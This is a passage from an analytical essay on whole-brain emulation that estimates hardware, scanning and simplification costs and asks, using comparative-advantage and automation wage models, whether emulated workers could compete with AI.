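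This would make the emulation faster but would not reduce the number of chips, which is determined by the synapses' memory. On 20,000 chips, the neurons' equations would take about 0.1 microseconds per step instead of 11, so the emulation might reach 20 times human speed if the network could deliver its spikes in time. An hour of thought would then cost $2,000, still ten times a senior professional's rate.

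To save memory, builders have to store less data for each synapse. The computer must store at least the synapse's strength and which neuron it reaches, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that some models store quantities like synaptic strength in 8 bits or fewer instead of the usual 64. At 45 bits each, 170 trillion synapses would take up just under a petabyte, or the memory of about 12,000 H100s. This doesn't include the extra quantities that a model of learning stores for each synapse.

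Linssen and Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, find no clear point at which a model becomes too simple. A simulated neuron's errors grow gradually as modellers divide it into fewer compartments, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. Longer time steps also save computing, but steps that are too long make the neurons start firing in artificial unison. Small errors may also add up. Geneticists have linked hundreds of gene variants to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect, and some of those genes affect details that a simple model omits, such as how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine.

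A simplified model can pass its tests even after losing the details that distinguish one brain from another. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations of a standard circuit model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface. Modellers can replace every connection strength in the circuit with the average for its group without changing the correlations between the neurons' firing. In a real brain, the differences between those strengths probably hold much of what the person has learned.

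In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta gives a general reason to expect simplified emulations to lose some of the brain's abilities. She compares two ways of signalling with an arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. Giving every angle a meaning lets the arm carry far more, but the code then depends on how arms move and is hard to transfer to another object. Because energy was scarce during evolution, she argues that brains must have used every property of living cells that could carry signals with little energy, including local chemical reactions. A model that keeps only the spikes would then lack some of the brain's abilities, while a model with all the chemistry might be too expensive to run.

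Chirimuuta's argument makes some loss likely but does not show how large it would be. She accepts that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail they can leave out, and she cites a greatly simplified model of cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. The loss would probably be most serious for learning, which depends on chemistry that today's network models omit. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum definition of a brain emulation includes full plasticity, neurons modeled in several parts, and the chemical systems that adjust whole regions. By that standard, a model with simple neurons and fixed synapses is not an emulation, even if it is useful.

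### Removing synapses and brain regions

The $40,000 price is already based on pruning some weak synapses. The essay it comes from suggests that builders might delete the weakest 50 to 90 per cent, which would cut the memory needed by a factor of two to ten.

Artificial neural networks provide an encouraging precedent. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues deleted the weakest connections from AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They could remove about half of the network's connections without losing accuracy, and almost nine-tenths if they retrained the rest.

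Retraining adjusts the remaining connections until the network passes its test again. This is a problem for an emulation, because those connections are the person's own and nobody has a complete test of a person. Linssen and Koene discuss similar damage, in which the software that traces a scanned brain misses some synapses. They think this could erase or distort memories from before the scan, as in amnesia. Deliberately deleting synapses could do the same.

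Leaving out whole brain regions saves less memory than expected from neuron counts. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A few people born without one have lived into adulthood with unsteady movement and slurred speech, so an emulation that does desk work and has no body might manage without it. But most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny cells with few connections. If the cortex has about 100 trillion of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, an emulation of the cortex alone would need about 60 per cent of the memory of a whole-brain emulation.

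Removing the brain stem would save almost no computation, because the regions outside the cortex and cerebellum contain fewer than a billion neurons in total. The brain stem also keeps the cortex awake, so removing it might leave the emulation in a coma, even though the emulation would have no heart or lungs to control.

### Chips designed for neurons

Neuromorphic chips are laid out somewhat like brains. They have many small processors, each with its own memory for a group of neurons, and a processor sends a message only when one of its neurons fires. This avoids much of the data traffic that makes brain models slow on ordinary chips.

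The best test so far used the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues ran a simple model of it on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips and compared its speed with that of Brian 2, a standard simulator for ordinary computers. In one experiment they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, which made a few hundred others fire. In the other experiments they made every neuron fire at a set average rate.

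| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2: time to compute one second | Loihi 2: time to compute one second | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 4.4 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 82 times |
| 1 | 10.1 seconds | 0.28 seconds | 37 times |
| 5 | 10.7 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 11 times |
| 40 | 14.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 2.4 times |

The two middle rows match the firing rates of human cortex, so they are the most relevant to an emulation. Longer time steps raised the advantage in the sugar experiment to about 350-fold. The team reported no timings for graphics chips, which would have been a harder test.

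Fitting the fly onto 12 chips also required all connections of equal strength into a neuron to share one entry in memory, which reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165. This works only if the strengths never change, so the model cannot learn, as an emulated worker would need to. A version that did not share entries this way took 20 chips, and the team had to discard some inputs to the most heavily connected neurons.

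Scaling up would be hard. Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, can hold 128 billion synapses, so on paper about 1,300 such machines could hold a human brain. That assumes about 111 million synapses per chip, but the fly model fit only about 4 million, partly because its irregular wiring used up the space for routing instructions. At the fly model's density, a human brain would need about 40 million chips. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (October 2026), which puts a worm's nervous system on the same kind of chip, still cited the fly model as the notable large-scale example.

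Senk and colleagues compare specialised hardware with graphics chips. By 2023, a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips could run the standard patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time, using 48 billionths of a joule each time a signal crossed a synapse. A single consumer graphics card ran it 3.7 times faster than real time and used 74 billionths of a joule. The cluster was about five times as fast as the card and used a third less energy per signal. Its chip technology was much older than the card's, so a modern version might have a larger lead.

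Going by the specialised machine's energy figure, emulating a human brain would take about 8 megawatts if each synapse carried one signal a second. That is about 400,000 times the power a brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $800 an hour, four times a senior professional's rate.

Chips designed to simulate neurons could still narrow the gap with AI, because they help emulations more than they help today's AI models. But a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage is small compared with a gap of about 100,000 times.

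### Training a network to imitate the emulation

Distillation could in principle save far more. Engineers would run the emulation, record what it does in many situations, and train an ordinary neural network to do the same. If *P* gives the emulation's probabilities for its next action after some history, and *Q* gives the network's, training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce

*L*(*θ*) = average of *D*(*P*(action | history), *Q*(action | history; *θ*))

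where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The network never has to simulate a neuron. If it could do the brain's work with Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and its calculations suited an AI chip, a single H100 could supply the arithmetic for $2 an hour. That is the best case, and nobody yet has an emulation to try it on.

Training would be easiest if engineers could use the emulation's internal activity. They could then replace one brain region at a time with a small network that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing ones. If the brain doesn't divide neatly into regions, they would have to train a network on behaviour, which reveals much less. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, so a person would have to talk for about 800,000 years to transmit the 10¹⁵ bits that a brain's connection strengths may contain. Most of those bits may not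 matter for a given job, but the new network can't learn a memory that never affects behaviour during training.

A few seconds of behaviour should be much easier to distil than months of it, partly because examples are cheaper. A million three-second examples would take 833 hours of emulated time and cost about $33 million at $40,000 an hour. A single example of how someone's opinions change over a year would cost $350 million at human speed. Engineers would need many such examples, since what a person comes to believe depends on what happens to them.

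Errors also accumulate, because the network responds to a history that includes its own earlier actions. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance each minute of doing something the original would never do, it would get through an hour without such a mistake 94 per cent of the time, but a 40-hour week only 9 per cent of the time.

Learning is the hardest thing to reproduce in a cheaper emulation. A brain's connections hardly change over a few seconds, so a network with fixed weights can imitate it for that long. Over months, the network would also have to copy how experience changes the person, such as which arguments persuade them, what they forget, and how a bad week affects their judgement. An employer needs this from a manager, but may not need any of it for a quick reply to a customer.

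Even a perfect distilled copy would produce the person's outputs through a different internal process, so under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### The shortcut dilemma

Critics of the emulated workforce argue that engineers can't make emulations much cheaper without ruining them until they know what matters in the brain. Once they know that, they can also build brain-derived AI, which uses circuits or principles taken from brains without reproducing a whole person. Employers would prefer this AI because they have no reason to pay for wandering attention, a need for sleep, or a poor memory for long numbers. An emulated accountant would soon be connected directly to the spreadsheet, since that would be faster than typing with simulated fingers on a simulated keyboard, and after enough such changes the worker would no longer be a copy of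 anyone.

Some of these changes are fairly harmless to the emulation's identity. People already use notebooks and telephones without becoming someone else, and a direct link to a spreadsheet may be no more drastic. Removing boredom or the wish to be paid would change the emulated person much more.

Hanson replies that brains, like tangled old software, are hard to understand, so owners could tweak an emulation but could hardly redesign it.

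Being hard to understand would not keep emulations from being altered for long, though, because people can improve a system without understanding it. Han's team deleted most of AlexNet's connections without needing to know what each one did. An emulation's owner could copy it, remove something from the copy, give the copy a day's work, and keep the change if the work was still good.

Such trials become affordable when emulated labour does. Running 10,000 trials of eight hours each would cost $3.2 billion at $40,000 an hour, but $800,000 at $10 an hour. If a million copies each worked 2,000 hours a year at the lower price, a change that cut running costs by 10 per cent would save $2 billion a year.

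Hanson's reply is more convincing for large changes. In a tangled system, a big alteration usually breaks several things at once, and a one-day trial would miss damage that takes months to appear. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including some that biological brains never develop. The law might also forbid the trials, because they would use copies of a person. Lightly altered emulations could therefore last for some time if no other kind of AI could do their jobs.

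Trial and error can find some shortcuts without anyone understanding the brain, contrary to what the critics claim, but it leads to much the same result. It preserves only what is tested, and an employer would test job performance. A worker's childhood memories or affection for her sister would survive only if removing them made the work worse. Employers could end up with something that was hardly a person, even if no one had set out to design it that way.

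Someone who wanted to survive as an emulation would need a very different test. Linssen and Koene propose comparing the emulation with the original person across many skills and memories, and rewarding similarity instead of performance. For example, the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. They expect operators to offer several grades of emulation at different prices, so the wealthy could buy more faithful ones.

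### Taking the algorithm and leaving the brain

Researchers have already turned some brain circuits into useful programs without first emulating an animal. The best-known example comes from the fruit fly's sense of smell. About 50 types of input cell send signals about a smell to some 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which samples about six of the inputs, apparently at random. An inhibitory cell then silences all but the most active 5 per cent. The cells still firing serve as a tag for the smell, and similar smells get similar tags.

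In 2017, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha used this scheme for similarity search, the task of finding the items in a collection that most resemble a given one. Their program multiplies the data *x* by a random matrix *M*, made up mostly of zeros with some ones, and keeps only the largest results:

tag = top 5% of (*M* × *x*)

The baseline was locality-sensitive hashing, a standard method that usually compresses data into a short code, while the fly's circuit expands it. On images of handwritten digits, with the shortest codes, average precision was 16 per cent for the standard method and 44.8 per cent for the fly's. The fly's random step also needed about a twentieth of the computing, because it mostly adds up a few inputs.

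Later researchers departed further from the fly's circuit. In 2020, Chaitanya Ryali and colleagues replaced the random connections with learned ones and got better search results. In 2021, a related team used the same kind of circuit to learn the meanings of words from text. It performed comparably to established methods such as GloVe and needed less computing to train. But the big search systems mostly use other techniques that were not based on flies.

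Research inspired by the worm *C. elegans* has a similar history. In 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues designed a controller that used camera images to keep a car in its lane. They borrowed the general layout of the worm's nervous system, in which sensory cells pass signals through intermediate and command cells to motor cells. The controller had 19 neurons, fed by an ordinary image-processing network, and handled noisy images better than larger conventional networks did. Some of the researchers later founded Liquid AI, whose 2025 language models have no worm-like wiring and mainly use convolutions and attention, which are standard components of modern AI.

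Connectomes can also constrain a network directly. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system with 64 types of cell, connected as in the real fly. They did not know the properties of the cells and synapses, so they found suitable values by training the model to detect motion in videos. The training used no recordings of brain activity, but the model's predictions agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies of the fly, including which cells respond to the direction of movement.

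This is encouraging for the science of emulation, because it shows that a wiring diagram and a task can reveal some of what the cells do. It doesn't give an employer a better motion detector, since the researchers were trying to explain the fly, not beat ordinary computer vision. Like emulations, brain-derived AI has to compete with purpose-built AI, and so far its successes have been in small, specialised tasks. Even if neuroscientists learned enough to make emulated workers cheap, employers might not buy them or the AI derived from them.

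## Could emulations keep some jobs once AI does most work better?

An emulation could be worse than AI at most work and still get hired. People still walk despite having cars, and still read paper books despite having e-books. In 2018 Hanson used examples like these to argue that emulated workers would hold many jobs for a long time, even if other software had taken over a lot of mental work before they arrived. He assumed less here than in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, where his premise was that emulations would come before any other kind of human-level AI.

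### Why old technologies survive

Hanson argued that an old technology is more likely to survive when the new one's advantage varies a lot between uses relative to its average. Asphalt is better than gravel on almost any busy road, so it carries most of the traffic, while steel is better than wood for some structures and worse for others, so builders use both. In his view, technologies that take over completely tend to arrive in one or a few large steps and share some simple core, while those built from many small innovations leave more room for alternatives.

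Mental tasks vary widely, as do human minds and computer programs, which suggests that people should lose their jobs to software slowly. But Hanson saw that software has an advantage in every task because chips, unlike brains, keep improving. This alone might lead people to lose nearly all their work in a short time. Emulations would cancel the advantage because they would run on the same chips as other software. He expected them to take back many tasks that people had recently lost to computers, and to keep those tasks for a long time because brain software is so well integrated.

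Hanson also had to rule out a sudden leap, in which one team finds a few key insights and builds a system that does almost everything better than any other system. He thought this very unlikely, because innovation in computer science had come in modest steps, as in most fields. Without such a leap, plenty of tasks should remain for emulations whenever they appear. Even if emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income at first, he thought *The Age of Em* would still be relevant.

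In the book, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 5 per cent of future situations, or 30 per cent if his key assumptions held. In 2018 he gave it an 80 per cent chance of being a useful guide and offered to bet at even odds. He called the new estimate unconditional, but the claim he offered to bet on applies only if emulations become as cheap as the median human worker. It covers a fixed number of doublings of the world economy, fewer than ten, counted from that point. The count has not started, because an emulation at $40,000 an hour is still too expensive.

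### Which premises have held up?

Mental work is still as varied as Hanson said, and AI's ability is uneven. Epoch's November 2026 tests found that leading models had trouble identifying the most important findings in their own research. It is less clear whether AI's cost advantage varies enough for emulations to keep some jobs. Suppose that the logarithm of this advantage follows a bell curve across all paid work. If AI is typically 100,000 times cheaper than emulations, as it was for the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, emulations would be cheaper for 10 per cent of the work only if one standard deviation were a factor of about 8,000. AI would then be more than 800 million times cheaper on about one task in six. If AI were typically only 1,000 times cheaper, a standard deviation of a factor of about 220 would be enough. Nobody has measured the real spread, but both of these would be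 very large for tasks that the same human brain can do.

Hanson was right that no single team would get far ahead of the others. Several companies reached broadly capable systems at about the same time by training similar networks on similar data. But this did not preserve the variety of mental work as he expected, because those networks share one general-purpose design. Hanson associated that kind of simple common core with technologies that take over completely.

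Emulations would run on the same chips as AI, but this helps them keep jobs less than it seems, because they would need far more chips to do the same work. In 2016, a reader commenting at Econlib raised this objection by asking whether anyone would really use an emulation of the world's best taxi driver to run a self-driving car.

### Comparative advantage and the same set of chips

The principle of comparative advantage explains how a worse producer can still find work. Two producers can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this to human workers. A boss who types faster than a secretary still employs one, because the boss has limited hours and can use them better elsewhere. Likewise, the supply of computing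 limits how much AI can do, so people may keep jobs that AI could do better.

Comparative advantage would not by itself keep emulations in work, because the chips that run them could run AI instead. In a hypothetical case, a set of chips running AI can make 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B in an hour, while the same chips running an emulation can make 1 unit of A or 2 of B. The AI gives up two units of A for each unit of B it makes, and the emulation gives up only half a unit, so the emulation has the comparative advantage in B. But an owner with two sets of chips would still do better to run AI on both, which could make 100 units of A and 50 of B in an hour, than to replace the AI making B with an emulation, which would make only 2.

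| First set of chips | Second set of chips | A in an hour | B in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes A | Emulation makes B | 100 | 2 |
| AI makes A | AI makes B | 100 | 50 |
| AI makes A | AI makes B for 2.4 minutes, then A | 196 | 2 |

Running AI instead of the emulation on the second set of chips raises the output of B from 2 to 50 without reducing the output of A. If buyers want only 2 units of B, AI can make them in 2.4 minutes and use the rest of the hour to make another 96 units of A. The emulation is therefore the wrong choice whatever buyers want. Comparative advantage shows what each producer should make when the producers are fixed, but here the owner can replace the emulation with AI by loading a different program.

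A biological person who makes 1 unit of A or 2 of B in an hour is in a different position from an emulation, because nobody can convert the person's hour into chip time. Without the person, an owner with one set of chips has to give up 4 units of A to get 2 units of B. If the person makes the B, the chips can make A for the whole hour. The person's work is therefore worth 4 units of A, four times what the person could earn by making A directly. The emulation's work is worth the same 4 units, but the chips it runs on could have made 100 units of A instead.

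Better AI would not necessarily reduce the person's pay. If AI became ten times as productive at both goods, it would need only a tenth of the chip time to make 2 units of B, but each hour of chip time could produce ten times as much A. The person's work would therefore still be worth 4 units of A. The emulation's work would also still be worth 4 units, but the chips running it could now make 1,000 units of A instead.

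Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who can talk to patients and advise other doctors, so that the computing AI would need for those tasks can be used to diagnose thousands of scans instead. An emulated radiologist would not free any computing for those scans, since it would need chips of its own.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a good living either. If AI became ten times as productive at B alone, the person's 2 units of B would be worth only 0.4 units of A, so the person would do better making 1 unit of A. That may be too little to live on, an outcome Epoch AI warns of in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he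 stressed that he had called well-paid human work possible, not certain.

An emulation would be in the same position as a person only if it ran on hardware that AI could not use, such as a chip that could only simulate neurons. Once the chip existed, running it would cost little more than electricity and upkeep. But when it wore out, its owner would have little reason to replace it, because the same money could buy AI chips. Hanson counted sharing hardware with AI in favour of emulations, but that sharing removes the protection that people have.

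The amount of AI work that could be done with the computing power an emulation uses is also growing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a fourfold yearly fall in the computing cost of a given AI task. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Cheaper chips would also make emulations cheaper to run, but better AI software would not. More advanced AI may need more computing, which would slow the trend for the most demanding work.

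### What work is worth when machines can do all of it

Adding an emulation to economists' models of wages under full automation shows how much it would have to earn. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing a machine needs for each. In its model, the economy needs every kind of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. In an automated task, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour.

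While labour is scarce, the model's equations give the following ratio between the wage *w* and the return *R* on a unit of capital:

*w*/*R* = [(*K*/*L*) × (1 − *Φ*)/*Φ*]^(1/*σ*)

Here *K* and *L* are the amounts of capital and labour, *Φ* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with *K*/*L* at 4.6, *Φ* at 0.608 and *σ* at 0.5, so a unit of labour earns nearly nine times as much as a unit of capital. If the capital stock stayed the same, the two would earn the same once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks.

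If the model also included an emulation that could do any human task but needed *k* times as much capital as a purpose-built machine, the emulation would be worth running only while *w*/*R* was greater than *k*. At the start of the simulation, it would be worth running if *k* were 5, but not if *k* were 1,000, the lowest value for Carlsmith's central case. Further automation lowers *w*/*R*, while investment in new capital raises it.

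The outlook for wages depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they don't, and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. In the paper's business-as-usual scenario, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep pace. With a steady return on capital, *w*/*R* would then take about 240 years to reach 1,000. If tasks do have a maximum complexity, machines eventually do everything and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does. In the scenario where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy ends up growing by 18 per cent a year.

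Korinek and Suh's case for a maximum complexity of human tasks is that the brain has limited computing capacity. A working emulation would be strong evidence for this maximum, because a machine could then do any mental task a person can. Successful emulation would therefore make it more likely that labour loses its scarcity value.

Their model also shows why chips may be especially expensive while AI is replacing people. When AI becomes able to do many new tasks at once, there isn't enough computing power to do them all, so people still do some of them. During this shortage, the chips that do one worker's job bring in as much as one worker's wage. An emulation uses as many chips as at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model, so if each copy could replace one worker, the emulation would have to be worth at least 1,250 workers to justify using those chips.

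Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, leaves more room for differences between tasks. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the world's computing capacity will grow without limit. Once AI does a kind of work, a person who also does it earns the value of the computing saved:

*W* = *r* × *α*

Here *r* is what a chip earns in an hour, and *α* is the number of chip-hours AI needs to do an hour of that person's work. For example, if AI needs 16 chip-hours and each is worth $2, the person earns $32 an hour. An emulation doing the same job would also produce $32 of work an hour, but it would run on chips that could earn $40,000 in that hour.

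In this model, an emulation is one more way of turning computing into work. Running at *s* times human speed on *n* chips, it uses *n*/*s* chip-hours for each hour of thought, so it can be the best machine for a job only if

*n*/*s* < *α*

An emulation running on 20,000 chips at one to five times human speed would use between 4,000 and 20,000 chip-hours (*n*/*s*) to do what a person does in one hour. One copy of a leading AI model uses 8 to 16 chips, so it would have to work on the same task for at least 250 hours, and perhaps 2,500, to use as many chip-hours.

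Restrepo expects AI to do at least some of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, even where people have a comparative advantage. The supply of people is fixed while computing keeps growing, so leaving any essential task entirely to people would eventually hold the economy back. But people may still be the only ones doing some non-essential work, such as crafts or hospitality. More than enough people would be available for these jobs, so wages would be too low to justify using computing to do them. Emulations would not benefit, because they need computing too.

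He also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, though labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic, partly because they make different assumptions about which resources are scarce. When they add a fixed supply of minerals to their model, wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even if some tasks always remain for people.

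*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds large differences in how much computing mental and physical work need. Arithmetic takes very little computing, but seeing, moving and handling objects may take far more. If they take enough, people could keep some essential physical jobs for a long time, or permanently if computing stopped growing. An emulation might suit these jobs because it would come with the brain's evolved control of movement, but it would need a robot body and would have to cost less than the person already doing the job.

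### Which tasks would be worth the chips?

To keep a job, an emulation must therefore use less computing than AI for the same result and cost less than a person who could do the work. If no suitable person is available, the human wage doesn't matter, but the result must still be worth the cost of the chips.

Emulations would find it hard to compete with AI's usual prices. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 a task, while AI agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. If emulation costs $40,000 an hour, $2.39 buys about a fifth of a second of emulated thought. Those models are now old, and the agents' work was not always good enough, so a fairer comparison would include the cost of checking and correcting it.

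In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI if the computing, retries and human review together cost no more than having a person do it. Suppose that AI needs $3 of computing and half an hour of review by someone who earns $200 an hour, for a total of $103. An emulation that took an hour to produce the same result, with no review, would have to cost less than $103 an hour to compete. Emulations could therefore compete with unreliable AI even if they cost more than its computing, but only if the extra cost were less than the cost of the human review they saved.

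A task must also be easy to separate from the work around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that a firm may give AI a step that a person does better, because AI does the steps before and after it. Suppose a job has three steps and a person takes 4 minutes to do the middle one. If AI does the other two and each result takes 5 minutes to check, the person spends 14 minutes on the job. If AI does all three, the person checks only the final result. Even if that result is wrong half the time and AI has to start again, checking takes 10 minutes on average. An emulation that was better than AI at scattered steps could lose them for the same reason, so it would be safer doing an entire job.

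Coordination jobs are a more promising candidate. According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine, but a worker with a different strength can be worth more. One of its simulations has ten productive workers for each coordinator. The coordinators are much less competent at individual tasks but far better at coordination. As AI becomes more competent, the productive workers stop working and the coordinators join AI teams, though the wages of both groups fall.

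A good coordinator's value grows with the size of the team. If an emulated manager cost $40,000 an hour and raised the output of an AI workforce by 1 per cent, it would pay for itself once the workforce produced $4 million an hour. A human manager who achieved the same improvement for $200 an hour would be much cheaper, so the emulation would need another advantage, such as working five times as fast or being a copy of someone too busy to hire. The emulation would also keep the job only if AI remained poor at coordination, despite the rewards for improving it.

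### Two bets

Hanson made an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox about which kind of human-level AI will dominate first. The bet will be settled when such AI first controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, counting human brains as part of what humans control. Hanson wins if AI closely based on emulations then controls most of the AI's share, and Fox wins otherwise. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in shares at the time of the bet is worth by then.

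Hanson reasoned that a complicated system, such as a language or a legal code, is very hard to replace once it has adapted to its surroundings over a long time. The world economy has adapted to human minds in great detail, so he expected machines built as complete copies of those minds to have a strong advantage. Large language models have since acquired some of this detail from human writing, without anyone copying a brain.

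Measuring success by computing power also favours emulations, because one emulated person would count as much as over a thousand copies of an AI model. A second bet, between Hanson and the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, avoids this problem by comparing how much automation by emulations and by AI built without copying a brain will contribute to GDP. Barnett put the question to the forecasting website Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. Around September 2024, the 71 people who had answered gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that in 2024 Hanson still expected emulations to arrive before other cheap human-level AI.

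Hanson could lose this bet with Barnett even if emulations earned enough to make *The Age of Em* relevant by the standard he set in 2018. That would happen if emulations earned 10 per cent of world income and other AI earned 60 per cent.

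## Could emulations arrive in time to be useful?

Emulations would be valuable to employers only if they became cheaper than people before human-level AI became cheaper still. As of late 2026, AI does a good deal of paid work, so emulations have already missed part of that opportunity.

### The cost of scanning a brain

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, was published in 1986 and cost about $5 million in 2025 dollars, or $16,500 for each of its roughly 300 neurons. Recent projects on small animals have lowered the cost to about $100 per neuron, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects about $1 by 2030. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1.

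Mammals are harder to map than these averages suggest, because their neurons are larger and branch more. Software traces the neurons, but people have to correct its mistakes. According to Schons, correcting a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while correcting a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that the male fruit fly's connectome is still the largest brain map. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

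In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the traces would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that cuts human checking about 80-fold, which would reduce the cost of correction to between $90 million and $260 million. Laboratories can also expand brain tissue to up to twenty times its normal size, which makes the connections visible under cheaper light microscopes. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take five years and cost $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

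He multiplies by about a thousand for a human brain, which gives roughly $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. The 2026 essay that priced an emulation at $40,000 an hour estimates a cost of only $4 billion, mostly for microscopes. It assumes that engineers can combine the best tissue-swelling method with much faster microscopes, whose resolution is still too low for this work. One of the microscopes now used with that method would take 900,000 years to image a human brain. One of the faster ones would take 16,000 years, so 16,000 of them could finish in a year. The project would also need 1,000 to 2,000 workers to cut the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre across, and treat them with chemicals.

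The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, but storing the result in the cloud at $20 per terabyte a month would still cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year.

All of these methods destroy the brain, so the builders could not rescan it if they found that they had missed an important molecule. They would therefore want to practise on whole mouse brains first. Scanning a living person in the same detail looks close to impossible, because magnetic resonance imaging blurs anything smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre and light microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep. Hanson expects enough people to volunteer for a destructive scan anyway.

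Copying spreads the cost of a scan just as it spreads the cost of training. If each copy works 10,000 hours, a $4 billion scan adds $400,000 to the price of each hour of work if there is one copy, $400 if there are a thousand and 40 cents if there are a million. Even a $100 billion scan would add only $10 an hour with a million copies. Sandberg notes in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) that this could leave employers with many copies of very few people.

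But the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 copies at once. Working round the clock for a year at human speed, they would produce 17.5 million hours of thought, and a $4 billion scan would add about $230 to the cost of each hour. The scan would be a small part of the hourly cost only once hardware was cheap enough to run large numbers of emulations.

### Missing recordings and unknown rules

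Modellers also need recordings from living brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. They last minutes or hours, and usually sample too slowly to catch each spike. When the worm is free to crawl, coverage falls below a third, because no software can track its neurons as it twists.

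In the 1980s, researchers could sample about five cells 200 times a second, for a total of 1,000 measurements a second. They can now sample a million cells 20 times a second, or 20,000 times as many measurements. Recording a whole human brain 200 times a second would require another 860,000-fold increase. That would take about 55 years at the same rate of growth, but physical limits will probably end that growth sooner, since electrodes damage the tissue they pass through and tissue scatters light.

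The alternative is to work out from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules to a scanned human brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about a similar idea, asking whether a perfectly preserved animal brain, plus recordings from other members of its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was a 40 per cent chance, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells before it died. Such recordings are not feasible at any useful scale in a human brain, so the lower figure is more relevant.

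Respondents also disagreed about what a scan would have to capture. About 70 per cent thought that memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, but a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry.

Plasticity is harder still, because modellers need the rules by which each connection changes over hours, days and weeks. The methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can look at each sample only once. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, fix them chemically after a chosen interval and measure what changed. The cost essay estimates $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million, but nobody knows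 how many are needed. The field would have to pay for most of this only once, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules that change it.

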